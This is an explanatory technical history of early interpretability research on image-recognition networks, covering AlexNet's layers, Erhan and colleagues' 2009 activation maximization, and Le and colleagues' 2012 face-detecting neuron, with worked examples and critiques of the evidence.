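# Interpreting neurons and representations in vision networks, 2009–2016

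## The networks and the questions asked of them

An image-recognition network is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for every label on a fixed list. Engineers choose its layout, but a training procedure sets its weights, the millions of adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. A trained network can label photographs very well even though the people who built it have little idea what the numbers it computes between the picture and the scores represent. Between 2009 and 2016 several research groups tried to find out, mostly by making pictures. Some of these pictures activate one small part of a network as strongly as possible, and others reconstruct a photograph from these intermediate numbers.

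Much of that work examined a single network, AlexNet. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained it on roughly 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a collection of web images sorted by human labellers. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, the averaged predictions of seven closely related networks left the correct label out of the top five guesses on 15.3% of test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. A single network had an error rate of 18.2%. Many later studies used CaffeNet, a pre-trained near-copy of AlexNet.

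### From pixels to labels

AlexNet's input is a square image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers in total. The first layer compares patches of this image with small blocks of weights called filters, each measuring 11 × 11 × 3. For each patch, the layer multiplies every weight in the filter by the corresponding colour value and adds up the 363 products plus a constant. The sum is large if the patch is bright where the filter has positive weights and dark where it has negative ones. The layer then moves the filter four pixels along and repeats the calculation, until the filter has covered the image. This sliding operation is called convolution, which is why the network is called a convolutional network.

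Each resulting number is a unit, or neuron. All the units that one filter produces across its positions form a channel, a grid that maps where in the image the filter's pattern appears. The first layer has 96 filters and therefore 96 channels. Papers use these terms inconsistently. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World*, use "neuron" for a whole filter, while Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, use "neuron", "cell", "unit" and "feature" interchangeably. Readers should therefore check whether an experiment on what a neuron detects concerned one position or the whole channel.

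ReLU (for "rectified linear unit") then replaces negative sums with zero, f(x) = max(0, x), and the result is the unit's activation. Max-pooling shrinks each channel's grid by keeping only the largest activation in each 3 × 3 neighbourhood, with neighbourhoods spaced two steps apart. This preserves how strongly the pattern appeared in a neighbourhood but discards its exact position. AlexNet pools after its first, second and fifth convolutional layers. Before the first two of these pooling steps, it also rescales the activations so that strong ones in some channels reduce those of neighbouring channels at the same position.

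Later convolutional layers work the same way, with the previous layer's channels in place of the three colours. A second-layer filter measures 5 × 5 × 48. The network was too big for one graphics card, so Krizhevsky and colleagues split it across two, and each second-layer filter takes input only from the 48 channels on its own card. Papers on AlexNet usually call the convolutional layers conv1 to conv5 and the three layers after them fc6 to fc8.

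| Layer | Weights feeding one unit | Units (channels × grid) | Width of receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 11 × 11 × 3 | 96 × 55 × 55 | 11 pixels |
| conv2 | 5 × 5 × 48 | 256 × 27 × 27 | 51 pixels |
| conv3 | 3 × 3 × 256 | 384 × 13 × 13 | 99 pixels |
| conv4 | 3 × 3 × 192 | 384 × 13 × 13 | 131 pixels |
| conv5 | 3 × 3 × 192 | 256 × 13 × 13 | 163 pixels |
| fc6 | 9,216 | 4,096 | whole image |
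| fc7 | 4,096 | 4,096 | whole image |
| fc8 | 4,096 | 1,000 | whole image |

The grid sizes are for CaffeNet's input, which is 227 pixels wide. A unit's receptive field is the patch of the image that can affect its activation, and its width can be calculated from the filter sizes and step lengths. The receptive field of a conv1 unit is 11 pixels wide, enough for a bit of edge, while that of a conv5 unit is 163 pixels wide and could hold a whole face.

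The letters "fc" stand for "fully connected". Every fc6 unit has its own weight for each of the 9,216 numbers that remain after the last pooling step, so the layer has about 37.7 million weights, well over half of the network's 60 million. The fully connected layers have no grid of positions. The last one, fc8, has one unit for each of the 1,000 classes. The softmax function turns the values of these units into probabilities by taking the exponential of each value and dividing it by the sum of all 1,000 exponentials.

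A layer's representation of an image, or its code, is the list of all its activations for that image. This list has 43,264 numbers at conv5 and 4,096 at fc7. Krizhevsky and colleagues had already looked briefly at the fc7 codes by retrieving the training images whose codes were nearest to those of a handful of test photographs. A photograph of a dog retrieved other dogs, and one of an elephant retrieved other elephants, in a variety of poses. The retrieved images were generally not close to the originals pixel by pixel. At least in the examples shown, the network had discarded pose by fc7 and kept the kind of animal.

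The training procedure gives few clues about how the network arrives at its labels. Krizhevsky and colleagues adjusted the weights to raise the log-probability of the correct label, averaged over the training images, in about 90 passes through the data, which took five to six days. The middle layers clearly matter, since removing any one of them lowered the accuracy of the network's top guess by about two percentage points. But the labels specify only what the final layer, fc8, should output, so they don't determine what the twelfth channel of conv4 should detect, or whether it should detect anything that people have a word for.

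### The gradient with respect to the pixels

Nearly every method for looking inside these networks relies on backpropagation, a calculation taken from training. Training a network requires knowing, for each weight, whether a small increase would make the output better or worse. Backpropagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams described in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), works this out for all the weights together by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards from the output, layer by layer.

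The same backward pass can hold the weights fixed and carry on down to the pixels. Choose a unit with activation a, and an image x. The gradient ∂a/∂x is then a list of 150,528 numbers, one for each colour value in the image. If the entry for the red value of some pixel is 0.02, raising that red value by 1 raises the activation by about 0.02. The list has the shape of an image, so one can display it as a picture. One can also follow it:

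x ← x + ε · ∂a/∂x

Here ε is a small step size. Each step changes the image in the direction that raises the activation fastest, and after many steps the unit is far more active than at the start. One can also replace a with another quantity, such as how closely the image's code at some layer matches a target code, and change the image until the two codes nearly match.

The gradient describes the effect of small changes to one particular image, and it may be quite different at another image. If a unit's weighted sum is well below zero, ReLU sets its activation to zero and small changes to the pixels don't affect it, so every entry of the gradient is zero. The gradient then gives no direction for a search starting from that image, unless the search uses the sum from before the ReLU.

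### Why pictures of the weights stop working after the first layer

In conv1, a unit's preferred input can be found by looking directly at its weights. Write w for a filter's weights, b for its constant and x for the image patch beneath it. The activation is max(0, w·x + b), so whenever the unit is active, its gradient is w, whatever the image. Among patches of equal overall contrast, the one that activates the unit most is therefore a copy of w. Since w has three colour values at each of 11 × 11 positions, it can be printed as a small colour picture of that preferred input.

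Krizhevsky and colleagues printed all 96 first-layer filters. Most show stripes of various widths and orientations, and others show coloured blobs. The filters on one graphics card were largely insensitive to colour, while those on the other were largely specific to it. This division appeared in every training run, regardless of the random starting weights.

A conv2 filter is 48 layers deep, and its layers aren't colours. It can be printed as 48 grey tiles of 5 × 5, but each tile means something only to a person who already knows what the corresponding channel below detects. The whole layer takes 12,288 tiles, and conv3 takes 98,304 still smaller ones. Even with that knowledge, one can't just combine the conv1 pictures in the proportions set by a conv2 filter, because the ReLU, the rescaling and the pooling come between the two layers. Which conv1 units are above zero, and which of nine neighbours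 the pooling selects, changes from image to image, so the gradient of a conv2 unit changes too. A unit that becomes active for an edge in any of several nearby places, for example, has a different gradient for each place. No single picture can therefore represent the unit, and the difficulty grows with every further layer.

### Three questions

Researchers asked three basic questions about these networks, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

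You can ask what a single unit responds to. The simple way to find out is to run a large set of photographs through the network and look at those that activate the unit most. But as Nguyen and colleagues point out, if the top photograph shows a bird on a branch, it is unclear whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch. The alternative is to build an image from scratch by following the gradient of the unit's activation. Erhan and colleagues introduced this method in 2009 as activation maximization.

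Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, also studied what a whole layer retains, by asking how much of an image can be reconstructed from the layer's code alone. If two different images have exactly the same code at fc7, all later layers process them identically, and the differences between them are lost. Differences that leave the code unchanged, or nearly so, are the layer's invariances.

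You can also take one prediction and ask which pixels mattered to it. If the network labels a photograph "leopard", for example, you can ask how much of the score is due to the spots and how much to the grass. An input-level attribution divides the score among the pixels in this way. It concerns one image, whereas a claim about what a unit responds to is supposed to hold across images. Units and layers are the main subject here, and attribution is covered near the end for comparison.

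### Electrodes

Physiologists had been studying for decades what single units respond to. Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, placed tungsten electrodes in the visual cortex of 24 anaesthetized cats, shone spots and slits of light into their eyes, and recorded when individual cells fired. Of several hundred cells, they studied 45 in detail, for two to nine hours each. For most cells, they found a restricted area of the retina where light changed the firing. They called this area the receptive field, a concept from Hartline's 1938 work. Light raised the firing rate in some parts of the field and suppressed it in others.

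One cell that Hubel and Wiesel recorded from fired strongly to a vertical slit of light, but not to a horizontal slit or to a spot covering the whole receptive field. They explained that the vertical slit fell on a strip where light excited the cell and missed the inhibitory flanks, while the other two stimuli covered both regions, so their effects cancelled. A conv1 filter with a stripe of positive weights between stripes of negative ones works in much the same way. Hubel and Wiesel also guessed that such cells might feed into others that need more complex stimuli, and people who look for faces and objects in the upper layers of a network have a similar hierarchy in mind.

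The extreme version of that picture is the "grandmother neuron", a cell that stands for one person or thing and fires whenever that person or thing appears. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, came closest to finding one. They recorded from eight epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted for clinical reasons. Of 993 recorded units (some were small clusters of cells that the electrode could not separate), 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded to varied pictures of the same person, animal, object or building. One unit, tested with 87 pictures, fired to all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own. Another fired to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, and her written name.

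The researchers declined to call these cells grandmother neurons, and their best reason is statistical. They had about half an hour per session and roughly 90 pictures. If each cell responded to only one thing, they would have been very unlikely to find it so quickly, so each cell probably responds to several. Some cells did respond to two different people. The same caution applies to an artificial unit tested on a limited set of photographs.

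The recorded neurons also differ in kind from the units of a network. The electrodes were in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, and Rey, Gori and colleagues later argued in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity* that its neurons tend not to represent sensory features at all. A unit in AlexNet responds only to information from pixels, and its training involved no names beyond the 1,000 labels. The network is also much easier to study. Researchers can inspect every activation, run an experiment for as long as they like, and use the gradient to find how to change the stimulus, whereas Hubel and Wiesel had to try one slit after another.

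### Running a network backwards

The idea of changing a network's input while its weights stay fixed is about as old as backpropagation. Williams (1986), in *Inverting A Connectionist Network Mapping By Back-Propagation of Error*, observed that one can solve for a network's input, weights or output given the other two. Running the network forwards gives the output, and training gives the weights. To find the input, one starts from a guess, runs it forwards, measures the squared error against the desired output, sends the error back to the input, and adjusts the input a little.

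Williams tried this on a small network he had trained to pronounce seven short words, including "can", "car" and "con". He fixed its weights and ran it in reverse to spell words from their sounds. He presented the sounds one at a time, adjusting the input about 50 times for each. "Car" and "con" share their first two sounds in his training data, so the vowel's spelling cannot be determined until the third. In every such test, the correct vowel was clearly ahead once the deciding sound had arrived.

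Three years later Linden and Kindermann (1989), in *Inversion of multilayer nets*, developed the method for any multilayer network with continuous activations and recommended it for examining networks, with feature detection among its uses. In both papers, many inputs can produce the same output, so the answer depends on where the search begins. Williams suggested looking for the solution nearest to a given starting point, or for one that meets several requirements at once. The problem is manageable with three letters to fill in, but with 150,528 colour values, nearly all the possible inputs look like noise to a person. Mahendran and Vedaldi note that the early inversion methods had nothing to steer the search towards natural images.

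## Activation maximization: Erhan and colleagues, 2009

The early inversion methods changed a network's input until its output matched a target. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues in Montreal ran the same kind of search on single units inside the network. Their technical report came out three years before AlexNet, and its networks are much smaller, with inputs of at most 784 pixels. At the time, researchers mostly compared deep networks by their error rates and by pictures of their first-layer filters. Erhan and colleagues wanted a method that could picture what a unit in any layer computes and would work on many kinds of network.

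### Two networks trained without labels

Until 2006 nobody knew an efficient way to train a network with many fully connected layers. Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, found one by training the layers one at a time, without labels. They trained each layer as part of a restricted Boltzmann machine, which has a layer of visible units and a layer of hidden units. In the first machine, the visible units are the pixels. Each hidden unit is either 0 or 1 and switches on at random, with a probability that depends on a weighted sum of the visible units. The same weights are used in both directions, so a pattern of hidden units also gives a probability for each visible unit.

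Training adjusts these weights so that the images the machine generates resemble the training images. The weights then stay fixed while a second machine learns to model the first machine's hidden units, and each later machine does the same for the one below it. The finished stack is a deep belief net. Because it models the training images, it can generate new images.

Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008), in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, built their stacks from denoising autoencoders instead. A denoising autoencoder takes in a damaged image, for instance one with randomly chosen pixels set to zero. It computes a layer of hidden units from that image, then a reconstruction from those units. Training reduces the difference between the reconstruction and the undamaged original, which requires the hidden units to capture how pixels in real images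 vary together. After training, the hidden units are computed from undamaged images and serve as input to the next autoencoder.

Erhan and colleagues trained a three-layer deep belief net and a three-layer stack of autoencoders. In the autoencoders, a hidden unit with weights w and constant b computes sigmoid(w·x + b) for input x, where sigmoid(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). This function rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. Images generated by a deep belief net can hint at what its units represent, but the group could not generate images this way from the stack of autoencoders. In both networks, however, they could compute the gradient of any unit's activation with respect to the pixels.

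### Searching for the best input

Erhan and colleagues recognized that the training or test images that activate a unit most may not reveal which feature it responds to. If the images all show a bird on a branch, the unit could be responding to either one. They also noted that someone has to decide how many images to keep and how to combine them to find what they have in common. Nguyen and colleagues later added that the most informative images for a unit may not be in the dataset.

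There is also no need to restrict the search to existing images. Write h_ij(θ, x) for the activation of unit i in layer j, where θ stands for all the network's weights and constants and x for the input. Training has fixed θ, so one can look for

x* = argmax h_ij(θ, x), over all x with ‖x‖ = ρ

The norm ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, and ρ is a fixed number. In this work, "activation" means the unit's weighted sum plus its constant, before the sigmoid. For a first-layer unit, this sum can grow without limit as x gets brighter, so the maximization problem has no solution unless the norm is fixed. With the norm fixed, the method gives the familiar filter pictures for the first layer and also produces pictures for units in the layers above.

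For those layers no formula gives the answer, and the group searched for it as follows:

1. Draw each pixel at random, independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels and take a step in that direction.
3. Rescale the image so that its norm equals the average norm of the images in the dataset.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the activation hardly increases any more.
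5. Run the whole search from nine random starts and keep the image with the highest activation.

One step size worked for all the units in a layer. The search doesn't keep pixel values between 0 and 1, so a finished image can contain negative values and is better read as a filter than as a photograph. Erhan and colleagues tried keeping the values in that range for digits, but the results were worse.

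Gradient ascent finds only a local maximum, and the activation of a unit two or three layers up could have many. For cases where different starting points led to different maxima, the group suggested averaging the resulting images, showing only the one with the highest activation, or showing them all. Averaging seems the riskiest, since the average of two inputs that excite a unit need not excite it.

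### Clamped sampling and sums of filters

Erhan and colleagues compare activation maximization with two other methods. One of them, also new, applies only to deep belief nets. Hinton and colleagues had already generated images of a chosen digit by fixing, or "clamping", the units for its label while the rest of the network's top layers ran freely. Erhan and colleagues instead clamped an ordinary hidden unit at 1 and repeatedly let its layer and the one below update each other in turn. Every 100 rounds, they passed the current state down through the lower layers to produce an image.

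The images are samples from p(x | h_ij = 1), the distribution of inputs the model generates when the unit is on. One can display many samples or just their average. The only setting to choose is the number of samples, but the alternating updates must move freely among the different kinds of image the model can produce, and sometimes they get stuck.

The other method came from Lee, Ekanadham and Ng, in *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2*. They trained a two-layer deep belief net on 14 × 14 pixel patches of natural images, with 400 units in the first layer and 200 in the second. To picture a second-layer unit, they added up the first-layer filters, each multiplied by the weight connecting it to that unit. Many of the resulting pictures show contours, corners or junctions of edges.

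This shortcut was reasonable for Lee and colleagues' network. They had trained it with a penalty that kept most units inactive most of the time, and most of the second-layer weights were close to zero, with only a few large ones. They also tested the units with drawings of angles in every orientation. The example units they show responded most when the lines of the angle coincided with the units' most heavily weighted filters.

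Erhan and colleagues used networks without this penalty. They judged 100 filters per unit to be the best number, but call this choice subjective. They also doubted the shortcut because keeping only the strongest connections ignores the rest of the layer below, which can be misleading, and because the sum leaves out the nonlinearity between the layers.

### How the three methods are related

Bayes' rule connects clamped sampling to activation maximization. Writing h for the chosen unit:

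p(h = 1 | x) = p(x | h = 1) · p(h = 1) / p(x)

Clamped sampling draws images from p(x | h = 1). Activation maximization looks, at least approximately, for the image with the highest p(h = 1 | x), because the probability that a unit is on rises with its activation. Since p(h = 1) is the same for every image, the second probability is proportional to the first divided by p(x), which measures how common the image is overall.

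Suppose a complete figure 3 makes up 30% of the samples when the unit is on and 10% of all the images the model generates, while a bare curved stroke makes up 1% of the samples and 0.1% of all images. Clamped sampling will produce thirty 3s for every stroke. But turning the unit on makes the stroke ten times as common and the 3 only three times as common, so activation maximization selects the stroke. If the samples were all nearly identical, the two methods would give the same result, as Erhan and colleagues show for the extreme case where p(x | h = 1) is concentrated on a single image.

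In Erhan and colleagues' experiments, the samples looked like training images, while activation maximization produced what looked like parts of images. They suggest that the parts may describe the unit more accurately, since a sampled image also reflects all the other units that were on. However, dividing by p(x) favours images that practically never occur, because their p(x) is tiny.

The sum of filters is related to activation maximization through the gradient. Take a second-layer unit with activation h = v′sigmoid(Wx), where the rows of W are the first-layer filters, v lists the unit's weights on them, and the prime turns v into a row. The constants are left out. By the chain rule,

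∂h/∂x = v′ · diag(s(1 − s)) · W, with s = sigmoid(Wx)

The factor s(1 − s) is the slope of the sigmoid for each first-layer unit. When a unit's input is near zero, the slope is near its maximum of 1/4. If this is true of every unit, the gradient points along v′W, the weighted sum of filters. Dropping the smallest entries of v then gives the shortcut.

A network with two input pixels shows where the shortcut fails. Let W be the identity matrix, so each first-layer unit applies its sigmoid to one pixel, and let v = (2, 1). The weighted sum of filters is then (2, 1). At x = (0, 0), both sigmoids have slope 0.25, and the gradient is (0.5, 0.25), which points in the same direction as the sum. At x = (4, 0), the first unit is saturated, with an output of about 0.98 and a slope of about 0.018, so the gradient is about (0.035, 0.25). Brightening the second pixel slightly raises the second-layer unit's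 activation about seven times as much as brightening the first by the same amount, although the first has twice the weight.

The two methods also produce different final images. Among all inputs of norm 4, the one that activates the unit most is roughly (3.1, 2.5), whereas the sum of filters, scaled to the same norm, is (3.6, 1.8). Their activations are close, at 2.84 and 2.80, but the sum of filters exaggerates how much the first pixel matters compared with the second. The sum of filters becomes less reliable as more units saturate and as more layers lie between the input and the unit.

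### Digits and patches

The group used two datasets. One consisted of 2.5 million 28 × 28-pixel images of handwritten digits, made by randomly deforming digits from MNIST, a standard collection. The other contained 100,000 patches of natural images, each 12 × 12 pixels.

The pictures grew more complex from layer to layer. In the networks trained on digits, some third-layer units produced shapes resembling digits. In the networks trained on natural patches, the second layer of the deep belief net contained gratings, and the second and third layers of the autoencoder stack contained units that detect corners, among other things. The first-layer filters of that deep belief net looked poor and lacked the clean, localized edges of the autoencoder's filters. Erhan and colleagues remark that they might have dismissed the network because of these filters, but its second layer contained edge-like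 features.

The group was most surprised by how little the random starting point mattered. Most of the nine searches for a unit ended in roughly the same image, with similar activations. They concluded that "either we are consistently lucky" or the activation of such a unit, as a function of the image, tends to have one dominant peak. In the second case, they argued, a picture of the peak characterizes the unit well.

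The evidence for a single peak is limited. The report shows the nine results for four third-layer units on each dataset but gives no count of how often the searches agreed. The starting images were also similar. Because every pixel is positive, two such random images have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, where 0 means unrelated directions and 1 means the same direction. Nine searches that start in the same region can miss a peak far from it.

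The group also tested whether each image was specific to its unit. They fed each image back into the network and recorded how strongly every unit in the set responded. They then rescaled each unit's responses so that units that respond to almost anything would not dominate. The strongest rescaled responses mostly came from units shown their own images, so the images were not just generic patterns that excite every unit.

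Maximizing a unit's activation does not guarantee an image specific to that unit. Nguyen and colleagues point out that in an ImageNet classifier, an image that maximizes the "hartebeest" unit is likely to excite the "impala" unit strongly too, since the two antelopes look alike, and that the chosen unit may not even be the most active in its layer. Maximizing the unit's softmax value instead favours images that excite it more than the other units in the layer.

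Erhan and colleagues compared the three methods on second-layer units of the deep belief net by visual judgement alone, as they acknowledge. For digits, the average of the clamped samples nearly always looked like a digit, or like two digits superimposed. The sum of filters seemed to recover only parts of the features that activation maximization found, and activation maximization gave the sharpest patterns. The group found these "more interesting", but a sharper pattern doesn't necessarily represent the unit more faithfully. Comparing the activations that the images produce wouldn't show which method is more faithful either, because activation maximization is designed to produce high activations. The group treated activation maximization and clamped sampling as complementary, because the first produces a feature without showing which images have it, and the second produces example images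 from which the viewer has to work out the common feature.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues used the method again in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (2010). They trained a deep belief net on deformed digits, trained it further with labels, and compared pictures of the same units before and after. The pictures changed little, even after 7.5 million updates, though they changed more in the third layer than in the first. In networks trained with labels from the start, the pictures of second- and third-layer units were harder to interpret and had little in common with those from the deep belief net.

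By then they had also become more cautious about what one picture can show. They wrote that a single image does not adequately represent a nonlinear feature, because it leaves out the other patterns that excite the unit. Even if a unit has only one peak, the picture doesn't show how far the input can move away from it, or in which directions, before the activation drops. Two units could have the same best input even if one tolerates shifts and rotations and the other tolerates neither.

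Others shared the concern that a unit's best input alone does not show its invariances. The Stanford web page *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances* pairs the best input with a picture of the invariances. Erhan's later talk, *Understanding Deep Architectures and the Effect of Unsupervised Pre-training*, presented tools for displaying a family of best inputs for one unit.

### Larger images

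The method failed when Erhan and colleagues enlarged the natural patches from 12 × 12 to 20 × 20 pixels, because the searches no longer converged on a single optimum. Clamped sampling also failed, because the samples for one unit were of many different kinds and their average was meaningless.

The group blamed the trouble with 20 × 20 patches on the variety of the images. They suggested that the methods may have worked on digits and very small patches because those are simple sets of images. The number of pixels can't be the whole explanation, because a 20 × 20 patch has 400 of them and the digits, which caused no trouble, have 784. The group didn't test their explanation, but they concluded from it that it is perhaps unrealistic to expect a simple picture of a higher-layer unit once the images get larger.

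They still had hope for convolutional networks, which researchers were just beginning to adapt to this kind of training. That same year, *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations* described a deep belief net that reuses a small number of feature detectors across a full-sized image. Its first layer detects edges, its second detects parts of objects, and its third detects objects.

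Units with shared filters can still have large inputs, though. In AlexNet, even a conv2 unit's receptive field is more than twice as wide as the 20-pixel patches, and its input is in colour. AlexNet also learned from labels alone, like the networks whose upper layers had been hard to interpret in 2010. There was therefore reason to expect that the 2009 method would find several optima per unit in AlexNet, and that the resulting pictures might not make sense.

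The second worry proved more serious. Nguyen and colleagues ran the search on CaffeNet's "bell pepper" unit with no further constraint. It produced fine-grained noise, unrecognizable to a person, that the network classified as a bell pepper. Fixing the norm doesn't prevent this, because it limits the overall strength of the pixel values, not their arrangement. Later work therefore added image priors, which steer the search towards natural-looking images. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several of them to produce more recognizable pictures than earlier versions of the method had.

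Nguyen and colleagues report that random restarts often lead to similar pictures even in large networks, but they don't conclude that a unit has only one preferred kind of input. A single unit can respond strongly to several distinct kinds of image, and researchers have had to devise special techniques to make the search find more than one. The agreement between restarts that impressed Erhan and colleagues may therefore reflect where gradient ascent tends to end up more than the full range of images the unit responds to.

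## The face neuron: Le and colleagues, 2012–2013

Erhan and colleagues judged their units by looking at visualizations of them. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) also measured how accurately each neuron in a very large network detected faces. The network had learned from unlabelled video frames, and its best neuron distinguished faces from other images with 81.7% accuracy.

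The work was published twice, in 2012 and 2013. The 2012 paper has eight authors, from Stanford and Google, and appeared at a machine-learning conference in Edinburgh. In 2013, Le published a four-page version under the same title at a signal-processing conference in Vancouver, as the only listed author. The two abstracts are nearly identical and describe the same network, training run and results. Some later papers cite only the second version. For example, *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) lists "Le (2013)" beside Erhan and colleagues as work on what a specific neuron computes.

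Most earlier methods for learning from unlabelled images had produced only detectors for edges and blobs. Le and colleagues suspected that this was partly because training was slow, which led researchers to use small networks and small images, typically 32 × 32 pixels. A convolutional deep belief net had already learned to detect faces, but its training images were all aligned pictures of faces, which amounts to some supervision. Le and colleagues were also interested in the conjecture that the brain contains "grandmother neurons", which respond selectively to a specific person or category. If a face-selective neuron could develop from unlabelled frames, a baby could in principle learn to group faces just from seeing many of them.

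### Nine layers and a billion weights

The network takes colour images of 200 × 200 pixels and passes them through three identical stages. Each stage has three layers:

1. In the filtering layer, each neuron computes a weighted sum over an 18 × 18 patch of its input, across all channels.
2. In the pooling layer, each neuron covers a 5 × 5 neighbourhood within one channel and outputs the square root of the sum of the squared values. This is called L2 pooling.
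3. The contrast normalization layer subtracts from each value a weighted average of its neighbours, then divides by a measure of how large the values around it are. What remains is how far a value stands out from its surroundings, and it can be negative.

Every position in the network has its own weights, unlike in AlexNet, so each neuron is tied to one region of the frame. This also helps explain why the network has a billion weights, about 17 times as many as AlexNet. Le and colleagues argued that unshared weights let a network learn to tolerate changes besides shifts in position.

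### Training on unlabelled frames

The network is an autoencoder, so training rewards it for reconstructing its input. For each stage, with training inputs x⁽ⁱ⁾, the objective is

minimize Σᵢ ( ‖W₂W₁ᵀx⁽ⁱ⁾ − x⁽ⁱ⁾‖² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀx⁽ⁱ⁾)²) )

W₁ holds the filters, and W₂ holds the weights that reconstruct the input from the filter outputs. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second term adds up the outputs of the pooling neurons, where Hⱼ lists the weights of pooling neuron j and ε is a small constant. Training adjusts W₁ and W₂ but not the pooling weights, which are uniform. Le and colleagues set λ, which balances the two terms, to 0.1 and trained all three stages together on the sum of the stages' objectives.

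The second term favours sparse activity, but it penalizes pools of filters rather than single filters. Suppose two filters each output 1, every pooling weight is 1, and ε is negligible. The penalty is √2, or about 1.41, if the filters belong to the same pool, and 2 if they belong to separate pools. Training can therefore lower the penalty by making filters in the same pool respond to the same images. The pooling neuron also gives the same output whichever of its two filters outputs 1 while the other outputs 0, so the pooled value stays the same if a slight change in the image moves the activity from one filter to the other.

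Le and colleagues call this network a sparse autoencoder, but the term now usually refers to a network that takes in the activations of another trained network, often a language model, and re-expresses them as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers use these newer autoencoders to interpret the other network, partly because its single neurons may not correspond to single concepts, a possibility Szegedy and colleagues raised for vision networks in 2013. The 2012 autoencoder takes in pixels, and Le and colleagues studied its own units, one of which is the face neuron.

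The training images were single frames from 10 million YouTube videos. To estimate how common faces were, the group ran a standard face detector from the OpenCV software library on 100,000 random 60 × 60 patches and found faces in fewer than 3%. Each copy of the network was spread across 169 machines. Five copies trained on different portions of the data, exchanging weight updates through shared servers without waiting for one another. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores.

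### Scoring each neuron as a classifier

Le and colleagues assembled 37,000 test images to look for a face neuron. The set contained 13,026 faces from the Labeled Faces in the Wild collection, and the rest were random ImageNet pictures. They resized the images to fit the region that the top neurons cover. For each neuron, they tried 20 equally spaced thresholds between its lowest and highest activations on the test set, classifying an image as a face if the activation was above the threshold. The neuron's score was its accuracy at the best threshold, and they reported the neuron with the highest score.

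They repeated the procedure for cat faces and human bodies, both of which are common on YouTube, using test sets with the same proportion of positive images.

| Detector | Faces | Human bodies | Cat faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best neuron with random weights | 67.0% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Best neuron in the first layer | 71.0% | 67.2% | 67.1% |
| K-means clustering | 72.5% | 69.3% | 68.5% |
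| Best linear filter | 74.0% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| Best neuron, trained without contrast normalization | 78.5% | 71.8% | 69.3% |
| Best neuron | 81.7% | 76.8% | 74.6% |

The paper is slightly inconsistent about the last row. Its text and a second set of figures in its table give 76.7% for bodies and 74.8% for cats.

Since 64.8% of the test images contain no face, a detector that always answers "no" is wrong on the other 35.2%. The face neuron is wrong on 18.3%, or about 6,800 images, so it makes about 48% fewer errors ((35.2 − 18.3) / 35.2). By the same calculation, the body neuron makes about a third fewer errors than always answering "no", and the cat neuron a little over a quarter fewer.

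The "best linear filter" is a more demanding comparison. Le and colleagues took 100,000 random patches from the training images, measured how closely each test image matched each patch, and chose the best patch and threshold. For faces, the best patch removes about 26% of the errors, so a single well-chosen template can achieve a good part of the face neuron's success. For cats and bodies, however, the best template is only about three points better than always answering "no".

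### Training without faces

The group also tested whether the neuron depended on faces in the training data. They ran the OpenCV detector over the training images, removed every image in which it found a face, and retrained the network. The best neuron's accuracy fell to 72.5%, slightly below that of the best linear filter.

This result is the strongest evidence in the paper that the neuron learned something about faces. If it had responded to a general property of photographs, such as a smooth light patch on a darker background, removing the faces should have made less difference. The control is imperfect because frames with faces usually also show hair, shoulders and rooms, so removing them changes how often the network sees those too. A further control, with an equal number of faceless frames removed, would be needed to rule out that the smaller training set caused part of the drop.

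### Pictures and tolerance to change

Le and colleagues next used two methods to find what activated the neuron most. They collected the 48 test images with the highest activations, and they searched for an optimal image with Erhan and colleagues' method. They considered the methods complementary, since the top images may reflect noise and the search may stop at a local optimum. Both methods indicated that the neuron responded most strongly to faces, and the other two neurons to cats and bodies.

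The optimized image is blurry but recognizably a face, even though the search had no image prior. An unconstrained search on CaffeNet's "bell pepper" unit produced noise. One possible reason is that an autoencoder has to capture enough of an image to rebuild it, while a classifier only has to distinguish the labels, but the 2012 experiments don't test this. The pictures are also weak evidence of how the neuron responds to ordinary inputs. The 48 top-ranked images are about 0.1% of the test set, and a neuron could rank only faces at the top and still misclassify thousands of images near its threshold.

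Le and colleagues also tested how the neuron's response changed when a face was shifted, rescaled or turned to the side. For shifts and rescaling, they altered ten face images and plotted the neuron's average response. For turning heads, they used ten sequences of photographs from another face database. They concluded that the neuron was robust to all three changes. Because the network has no shared filters, it must have learned much of this robustness from the frames. But ten faces are a small sample, and an average can hide individual faces for which the response drops sharply.

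### How much the score supports

Le and colleagues chose the neuron and its threshold on the same images they used to report its accuracy, which biases the figure upwards. A separate test set would have been better, but the bias is probably small. With 37,000 images, chance variation in a measured accuracy is about 0.2 percentage points, so picking the highest-scoring of even a million equally good neurons would add only about one point. The network with random weights went through the same selection and reached just 67.0%.

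The group trained the network without labels but used 13,026 images known to be faces to identify the face-detecting neuron. This selection qualifies the claim that the network learned to detect faces without labels.

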